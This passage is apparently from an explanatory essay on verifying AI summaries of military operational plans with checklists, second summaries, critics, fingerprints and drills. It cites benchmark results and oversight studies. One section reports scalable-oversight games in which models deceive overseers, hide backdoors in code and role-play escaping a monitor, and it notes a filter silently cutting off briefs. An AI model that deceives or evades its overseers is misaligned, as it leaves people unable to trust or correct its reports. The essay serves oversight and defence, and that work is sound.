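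War on the Rocks points out that an adversary can exploit officers who defer to a planning system by feeding it decoys and false signals. If a false report says that small boats in the port carry explosives, the plan may rely on it. Every summary can then be faithful to the plan, and models from three developers can agree, because they all read the same false report.

Because plans are secret, only some people may read them, and deadlines can keep those people from reading a plan in full. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns that automation bias, relying too much on automated suggestions and ignoring contrary information, grows considerably under time pressure, heavy mental load and high stakes. The labelers in the 2022 experiment had no time limit, and no lives depended on their work.

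### Studies that come close

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested critics, debate or second summaries on summaries of operational plans. Researchers mostly judge military planning models by measures of tactical success, according to *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of language models in military decision-making. Two other 2026 studies test ways to criticize or stress plans, but not summaries of plans.

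In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) built 50 artificial scenarios, ten of them humanitarian evacuations. Five program modules each proposed a course of action, and simulated opponents responded to each proposal. The software then revised the two best proposals by adding countermeasures against the opponent's strongest response. It chose a revised plan as its final one in 76 percent of scenarios, but the revisions reduced the opponent's pressure by only 0.002 on the study's own scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. The software assembled plans largely by random sampling, without a language model, and no human reader took part.

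Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, tested plans in a combat simulation against an opponent that predicts where the most important units will go. This opponent suppressed the attackers 31.8 percent more than a conventional rule-based one, so it was a stricter test. Huang and colleagues argue that language models that judge plans from text alone can be overconfident and miss impossible maneuvers or conflicts between actions. A simulation might well expose the conflict between steps 12 and 27 of the port plan, but only if it models radios and counts harm to civilians. The study measured mission success, operational cost and deviation from the planned routes, and shooting at a fishing boat might not affect any of these.

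### MA-Bench: twenty models and 1,257 requirements

The most informative test on military planning material, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), tests models on writing an analysis, not on checking one. Twenty models carried out mission analysis, the step in which a staff reads the whole situation and defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises involving real countries. Each came as a packet of ten to twelve documents, such as intelligence summaries, orders of battle and legal annexes, totalling 36,000 to 243,000 characters. The packets were deliberately incomplete and partly contradictory.

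A model had to write a brief of at most 3,000 words from each packet. The experts had also written 1,257 pass/fail requirements, between 74 and 170 for each crisis. Most describe something a good brief should contain, and the rest describe harmful moves it should avoid, such as presenting an unconfirmed report as fact. An AI judge, GPT-5.6, compared each brief with the requirements.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right, and the worst got 38 percent. With only ten crises, the test can't reliably separate models that scored close to each other. Across all models, success depended on how directly the documents gave the answer:

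| Where the answer was | Share of requirements met |
|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58% |
| Spread over several facts | 49% |
| Had to be inferred | 33% |

When a brief failed to meet a requirement, 60 percent of the time it left out the required information entirely, and less than 2 percent of the time its content was incorrect or unsupported. These figures come from a keyword search that left 28 percent of the failures unclassified, so the true share of omissions could be higher.

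One failure closely resembles the port summary. A packet named seven governments that had offered help or agreed to take refugees. The brief by Claude Opus 5 cited the paragraph naming them three times but called them only "willing regional partners". A reader who checked the citations would have found them all correct, just as an approver might find nothing wrong with "respond to threats under standing rules".

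The 58 percent is probably the closest available figure for the fidelity of AI summaries in military planning. The models left out or mishandled the other 42 percent of the plainly stated facts that experts wanted in the brief. But a mission analysis is more than a summary, and nobody had told the models which facts the experts would look for. The length limit also lowered scores, because several models often exceeded it and the software cut off the end of their answers. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report results without the limit for two models, and both scored somewhat higher. More reasoning before the answer made no consistent difference.

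Models did best on constraints, meaning what the force must or must not do. They met 72 percent of the requirements in that category, which is mildly encouraging for rules like step 27. They did worst, at 31 percent, on the information a commander would still need before deciding. An approver who relies on a model's summary may therefore learn most of the rules but not what information is still missing.

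The average score can hide a serious mistake. MA-Bench gives each requirement a weight of 9, 5 or 2, depending on its importance, and subtracts 5 or 9 for a harmful move. The score is

$$S = \frac{\text{weight of requirements met} - \text{weight of harmful moves made}}{\text{total weight of requirements}}.$$

The requirements for one crisis have a total weight of about 720 on average, so one of the most serious mistakes lowers the score by only about 0.01. A summary that omitted step 27 could still get an excellent score.

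### How far the experts agreed

Four trained military planners graded 190 items from the briefs, to test whether the AI judge could be trusted. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured agreement with a coefficient called kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which graders agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The planners reached 0.42, which is moderate. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, that corresponds to agreeing in 71 percent of cases. On 26 items, they split two against two.

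The AI judge agreed with the planners about as well as they agreed with one another. Both kinds of agreement were lowest on harmful moves. For the gravest moves, the kappa between the judge and the planners' majority was only 0.21. Confusing instructions explain part of the low agreement, because a "pass" on such an item meant that the brief had made the mistake. The sample is also small, with 22 verdicts on the gravest moves. Still, approvers care most about these items, and even the planners' verdicts on them are an uncertain standard.

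There is no human baseline. The planners graded briefs but didn't write any, because writing one takes a planning team a week or more. It is therefore unknown whether a human staff would have met 62 percent of the requirements or 90 percent.

Scale AI, the lead author's employer, sells planning software. It won the contract for Thunderforge, a system of AI planning tools for US commands in the Pacific and Europe (DefenseScoop, 2025). It later won a larger contract for sorting data and supporting decisions (Bloomberg, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*, 2026). Meta, an investor in Scale AI, makes the model that came first. A second judge, from Google, put the same model first, and Scale AI has published the packets, requirements and verdicts so others can check the result.

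### What graders with a checklist can show about critics

MA-Bench does not show that an AI critic could check a plan about as well as a trained planner. The judge only had to decide whether the brief met each requirement on a list that experts had written for that particular packet. It never saw the packet, so it did not check the brief against the source documents. A critic of a new plan has the documents but may have no such list.

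Much of the accuracy seems to come from the list. When two models from the same GPT-5.6 family wrote briefs without it, they got only 51 percent of the items right. A model can thus recognize whether a point is present but still fail to produce that point without the list. The results on clinical notes support the same reading, since checkers found more omissions there when they listed the facts first.

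An expert list also helps decide what matters. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of details in medical consultations, the models' agreement (kappa) was only 0.18. A different pair of models, given written definitions of each grade, reached 0.66. The details graded also differed, so the definitions may not explain the whole improvement, but a checklist for plans should probably include definitions of each grade.

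The approver's staff can write a list of questions before the plan exists, but it will be weaker than the lists in MA-Bench, because the experts who wrote those knew what was in the packet. Officers writing in advance can ask who may open fire and on what evidence, because these questions apply to almost any operation. They are less likely to ask whether the drones and the fishing boats will be on the same radio channel.

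### When the overseen model is stronger

A critic may also be less capable than the model it checks. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it. They gave each model a rating for each role, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the other model's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

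$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

An overseer whose rating in the game is 400 points lower therefore wins about one time in eleven. Engels and colleagues then worked out how skill in each game depends on a model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. From this they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead in general ability:

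| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side as judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping | 9.4% |

These figures already allow for a chain of increasingly strong overseers where that would help. The success rates generally fall further as the gap widens. The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

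In the wargame, one model plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company, another plays the monitor, and a third narrates five simulated months and decides whether the AI escaped. The game involves no military plans, and Engels and colleagues concede that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. All four games used models that are now old, and those models deceived the overseer because they were following instructions.

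The overall pattern may be more useful than the exact numbers. In Debate and Wargames, greater capability barely helped models get past the overseer, but it did help overseers stop them. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attacker more than the overseer. An organization can choose a critic about as capable as its summarizer, since several developers offer models of similar strength. It can't do the same for the approver, who has to judge the result with the same abilities as before.

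### Eight real alarms out of 206

Even a fairly good critic will mostly raise false alarms if serious flaws are rare. Take an invented case in which 10 of 1,000 plans have a serious flaw. The critic catches 80 percent of the flawed plans and wrongly flags 20 percent of the others:

- It flags 8 of the 10 flawed plans.
- It also flags 198 of the 990 sound ones.
- Of its 206 alarms, 8 are real, or about 4 percent.

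In general, if a share $\pi$ of plans has a flaw, and the critic catches a share $s$ of those and flags a share $f$ of the sound plans, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The result depends heavily on how common flaws are and on how often the critic is wrong about sound plans:

| Flawed plans per 1,000 | Share of flaws caught | Share of sound plans flagged | Real alarms |
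|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 20% | 8 of 206 |
| 10 | 80% | 2% | 8 of about 28 |
| 100 | 80% | 20% | 80 of 260 |
| 500 | 80% | 20% | 400 of 500 |

The last row shows what officers would see in a drill where half of the plans have a planted flaw, and they would learn from it that alarms are usually right. If flaws in operational plans were as rare as in the first row, 24 out of 25 of the same critic's alarms would be false.

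A critic like that can still be worth having. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the 206 alarms take about 34 hours, while reading all 1,000 plans at 45 minutes each would take 750 hours. But in this example, there is a more than 40 percent chance that the first 20 alarms are all false, and by then an approver may have begun to dismiss them unread. Quotations from the plan help because they can cut the time needed to check many alarms from ten minutes to one.

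The critic's error rates on test material also do not reliably predict its error rates in operational use. Fox and colleagues set their checkers' thresholds on notes with planted errors, but none of the thresholds carried over to 261 notes from commercial products. A critic of plans would likewise need to be adjusted with plans from the headquarters that will use it.

### Showing a secret plan to a second developer

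Second summaries and outside critics require another company's model to read the plan. Until 2026 that was hardly possible for secret US plans because, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, Anthropic's Claude models were the only AI tools permitted in classified settings.

The Pentagon has since made agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that the agreements cover networks for information up to the secret level and for more restricted material. A second developer's model can therefore run inside the secure network, so the plan does not have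 to leave it. The eight companies may still offer fewer than eight independent models, because a cloud provider can host another company's model.

A developer's models can also become unavailable. Anthropic wanted contractual assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose, and the dispute went to court. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief as saying that relying on one company would have been irresponsible. By September, the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). An organization that needs models from two developers for its checks should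 therefore already have tested models from a third.

A supplier's safety filter can also cut off a model's output. In MA-Bench, the filter on Claude Fable 5.1 stopped nine of the model's 50 briefs mid-sentence, without any message. If this happened to a second summary, the approver might think the missing text was left out deliberately, or might not notice that it was missing.

Summaries and critiques can be more sensitive than the documents they draw on. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, a Broadcom executive gives the example of an AI system that could combine maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment records into a list of the units most likely to have problems, even though no single document contained that assessment. Similarly, a good critique of the port plan lists its weak points, and that list would probably be more useful to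 an enemy than the plan itself.

Some parties, such as an ally whose ships take part, may have to rely on a check of a plan they aren't allowed to see. Zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic methods for proving a claim about hidden data without revealing the data. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no single method of this kind works for every check that depends on an outside judgment, such as a lawyer's opinion.

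Asking an outsider to check a secret plan can reveal part of it. An outside lawyer, for example, cannot judge whether step 27 is lawful without seeing it. Debate has a similar problem, because if both debaters know the plan, the dishonest one can reveal it. The proof covers checks in general, so particular ones may still be possible. Calculations that need no outside judgment, such as whether the fuel loads add up, can remain private.

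Chiesa and colleagues also found that the problem can be avoided if whoever gives the judgment digitally signs the question and the answer. For the port plan, a legal adviser with the right clearance would read step 27 and sign an opinion on it. Software could then prove to the ally that signed opinions support the claim that the plan is lawful, without revealing the steps. The ally would have to trust the adviser, but not the summarizer or the critic.

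### One procedure for the port plan

The three checks have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. For the port plan, a combined procedure could work like this:

1. Before any model drafts the plan, officers who have run evacuations write a checklist. One question is "Under what conditions may anyone fire without asking a person first?"
2. When the plan is finished, software computes a fingerprint of the whole file, including the annexes. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character.
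3. Two models from different developers each summarize the plan in a new session. Both also answer every question on the checklist and cite the step that each answer comes from.
4. A critic, from a third developer if possible, reads the plan and both summaries. It lists every step that authorizes force or endangers civilians, looks for steps that conflict, and quotes the plan for each objection.
5. Software confirms that all the outputs are complete, that each quotation is in the plan, and that every model read the file with the same fingerprint.
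6. The approver looks up the disputed steps in the plan, reads the steps next to them, and then signs the fingerprint along with the summary.

If only one of the two models cites step 27 when it answers the question about firing, the approver sees the difference and reads the step. If both models answer "never", the critic can still find step 27 when it lists the steps that authorize force. If the critic also misses it, the approver signs the plan without being told about the rule in step 27.

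The conflict over radio channels is harder to catch because none of the checklist questions mentions channels and both summaries may leave them out. The critic could notice the conflict by comparing steps 12 and 27, and a rehearsal with real radios would expose it. Discovering that the report about explosives was false requires someone who can question the intelligence, because no part of the procedure would reveal it.

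The fingerprint shows whether a plan has changed since it was checked. A staff officer might shorten the limit in step 27 from 60 seconds to 20 after all the checks are done, on the evening before the approver signs. The new file would have a different fingerprint, so the software would require new checks. The drones' control software should also reject any file whose fingerprint the approver has not signed. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use the same technique to link every score in MA-Bench to one version of a packet.

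The table gives rough, invented times for the port plan.

| Part | What it can catch | People's time | What a drill would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Dangers that officers know from experience | Two hours for the staff, once for each type of operation; 3 minutes for the approver | Share of planted dangers that a question covers |
| Two summaries | Omissions and errors that only one model makes | 6 minutes | Share of planted dangers that at least one summary reports |
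| Critic | Rules that both summaries leave out, and conflicts between steps | 5 minutes | Share of flaws caught, and share of sound plans flagged |
| Look-up in the plan | False objections and misleading answers | 10 minutes | Share of disputes that the approver settles correctly |
| Fingerprint | Changes to the plan after the checks | Seconds | Share of altered files that the software rejects |

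The approver spends 24 minutes in total. Reading all 40 steps would take up to 45 minutes and would be a better check, so the approver should read a plan this short if there is time. The procedure makes more sense for a plan with hundreds of pages, which takes days to read. The look-up would also take longer, but only in proportion to the number of disputes.

In an emergency, the approver may have ten minutes. They could sensibly skip the general summaries and look up only the answers about the use of force. If there isn't time even for that, they can approve the buses, berths and medical tents, hold back step 27, and order that no drone fire without an officer's approval. The evacuation can then start without the unchecked part taking effect.

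### Drills for the whole procedure

Nobody has tested this combination, so an organization would have to test it in drills. It could take sound plans and make two versions of each, one with a planted flaw and one without. It could then measure how often the procedure catches the flaws and how often it raises false alarms on the sound versions. No approver should see both versions of a plan, because they will recognize it the second time.

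Planting an omission is hard because documents often repeat the same fact. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and 44 percent of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A tester who deletes the 60-second rule from a summary must check that no other sentence hints at it. The tester should also plant only one omission at a time, since *AbsenceBench* found that models have more trouble noticing omissions when there are fewer of them.

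The tester must also confirm that the change reached the file. Vidra and colleagues found that a setting meant to change how each scenario was framed had no effect on the plans, because their software stored it as a label and then ignored it. In a drill, a flaw could similarly appear in the tester's records but not in the plan, and the critic would be wrongly marked down for missing it.

Reliable results need a fair number of plans. If the procedure catches 40 of 50 planted flaws, its true detection rate could be from about 67 to 89 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it flags fewer than 2 percent of sound plans would require testing it on about 150 sound plans with no false alarms. Most of the plans in a drill should be sound anyway, so that officers get used to alarms that are usually false.

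These checks need to be tested together, by measuring the share of flawed plans that the approver signs at the end. If two summaries and a critic each missed 20 percent of flaws independently, all three would miss only 0.8 percent. But models tend to miss the same things, so multiplying the results of separate tests is likely to understate how many flaws get through. To measure what the critic contributes, the organization can give the same plans to two groups of approvers, only one of which has the critic. If both groups sign the same share of flawed plans, the critic is taking up approvers' time without helping them catch flaws.

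Human readers are a useful comparison, but they miss errors too. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors and about the same share of the omissions. Some officers in the drill should therefore read the whole plan without AI help. If they catch fewer planted flaws than approvers who use the procedure, that is a good reason to adopt the procedure even for plans short enough to read in full.

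Half of the drills should have a realistic deadline. An approver who settles nine out of ten disputes correctly when given an hour may settle only six correctly when given ten minutes, and the organization needs to know the second figure before an emergency. It should also repeat the drills whenever a developer updates a model or it changes suppliers, since the earlier results apply to models no longer in use.
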